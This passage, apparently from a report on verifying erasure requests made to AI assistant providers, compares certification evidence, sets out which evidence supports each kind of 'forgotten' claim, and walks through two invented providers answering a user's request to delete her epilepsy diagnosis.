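Neither edition covers the mechanisms of deletion or their reliability. A company could have all the policies that ISO/IEC recommends and still have a purge job that fails every night. An auditor can use the guideline's definition of deletion, but has to check the databases to find out whether the data was deleted.

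More general certificates are less direct evidence of deletion. The EDPB lists using ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 among good practices, but these standards cover security and quality management, and a certificate doesn't establish that anyone checked whether a deleted note was still stored. SOC 2 reports, which many American companies give their customers, always cover security but cover privacy only if the company chose to include it. An auditor who receives one should check its scope and whether its tests included a deletion.

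### Matching the evidence to the claim

Companies use "forgotten" for several different claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Finding that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant will not mention it" | Silence in varied questions after the deadline, while a control account still reveals its planted fact. This supports only a low leak rate | One answer that reveals the fact |
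| "The assistant cannot retrieve it" | The code that blocks retrieval, and logs of complete prompts in which neither the fact nor an instruction about it appears | The fact in any prompt, even if the answer leaves it out |
| "We have removed the record" | Unfiltered searches of the live table, replicas, history tables and index that find nothing, and a matching purge log | A row with a deletion date and its text intact, or a vector still in the index |
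| "Nothing is recoverable" | All the evidence for removal, in every place on the map, plus traced derived copies, expired backups or destroyed keys, and a failed attempt to infer the fact from what remains | Any readable copy, or a set of surviving records that gives the fact away |

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the next. Even the evidence in the last row supports "nothing recoverable" only for the copies that the company and the auditor know about.

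### Two answers to Ana

Suppose Ana has told two invented providers, Alder and Birch, about her epilepsy. On 1 June she asks both to erase that information, and both reply on 1 July.

Alder reports that it put 60 questions to its assistant in her account and that no answer mentioned epilepsy. At best, this puts the leak rate below about 5 per cent. Alder can truthfully write:

> Our assistant did not mention your diagnosis in 60 test answers. We have not checked whether we still store it.

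On this evidence, Alder can't truthfully say that it has deleted the diagnosis or that its assistant can't retrieve it. It may have deleted the note. But it owns the database and could have searched for the note in less time than it took to ask 60 questions, so Ana has reason to ask why it didn't. If she complains, the authority so far has nothing from Alder that demonstrates erasure.

Birch deleted her note and the chats on 3 June, rewrote her memory summary from the remaining chats and deleted the April plan. It has the purge log, and an auditor's unfiltered searches found nothing in the live systems. Birch makes a full backup on the first day of each month and keeps it for 60 days. The backup of 1 May expired on 30 June. The backup of 1 June, which Birch made a few hours before Ana's request, expires on 31 July. Birch can write:

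> We have deleted your diagnosis from our live systems, along with the summary and travel plan we made from it. One backup, made on 1 June, still contains it. We will delete that backup on 31 July, and if we have to restore it before then, we will delete your data again. Your connected calendar still shows an appointment with a neurologist.

Birch admits in this letter that a copy survives, but the letter is still much better news for Ana than Alder's. Birch can't yet say that it has deleted everything. On 1 August, after checking that the backup is gone, it can say that it has deleted every copy it knows of. It still shouldn't promise that nobody could work out the diagnosis, because the assistant can read the appointment in her calendar. A regulator might object that 60 days is too long to keep a backup, but Birch has at least given Ana the dates she would need to make a complaint.

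### What the checks expose

An auditor who searches a memory store directly for Ana's notes can see other users' private information, such as their illnesses and debts. Using planted accounts avoids most of this, and some controllers in the EDPB's investigation already train their staff with fake erasure requests. For real requests, an engineer can run the search while the auditor watches, and show only the number of matches. A count of zero could also come from a badly written query, so the auditor should have the engineer run the same query on a planted record that still exists.

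Testing from outside doesn't expose other people's data, but it takes far longer. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours to collect answers from five assistants, and still couldn't see what the companies had stored.

Gathering this evidence can also create a new record of the fact Ana wanted deleted. A search for "epilepsy" in her account may write the word into the database's query log, next to her account number. Searching by record number avoids this, but it won't find copies in other records. To find those copies, the company can search a temporary copy of her records with logging turned off, then destroy the temporary copy.

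Saleh and colleagues used a keyed hash to recognise a deleted value without storing it in readable form. An outsider who steals the hash can't test a list of illnesses against it without the secret key, but the company has the key and could. The method also recognises only the exact text, so if the deleted value was "epilepsy", it misses every other wording and even "Epilepsy".

If an auditor finds Ana's note, the audit file should be as neutral as the company's own deletion record and give only the row number, the date of the search and the fact that the text was still readable.
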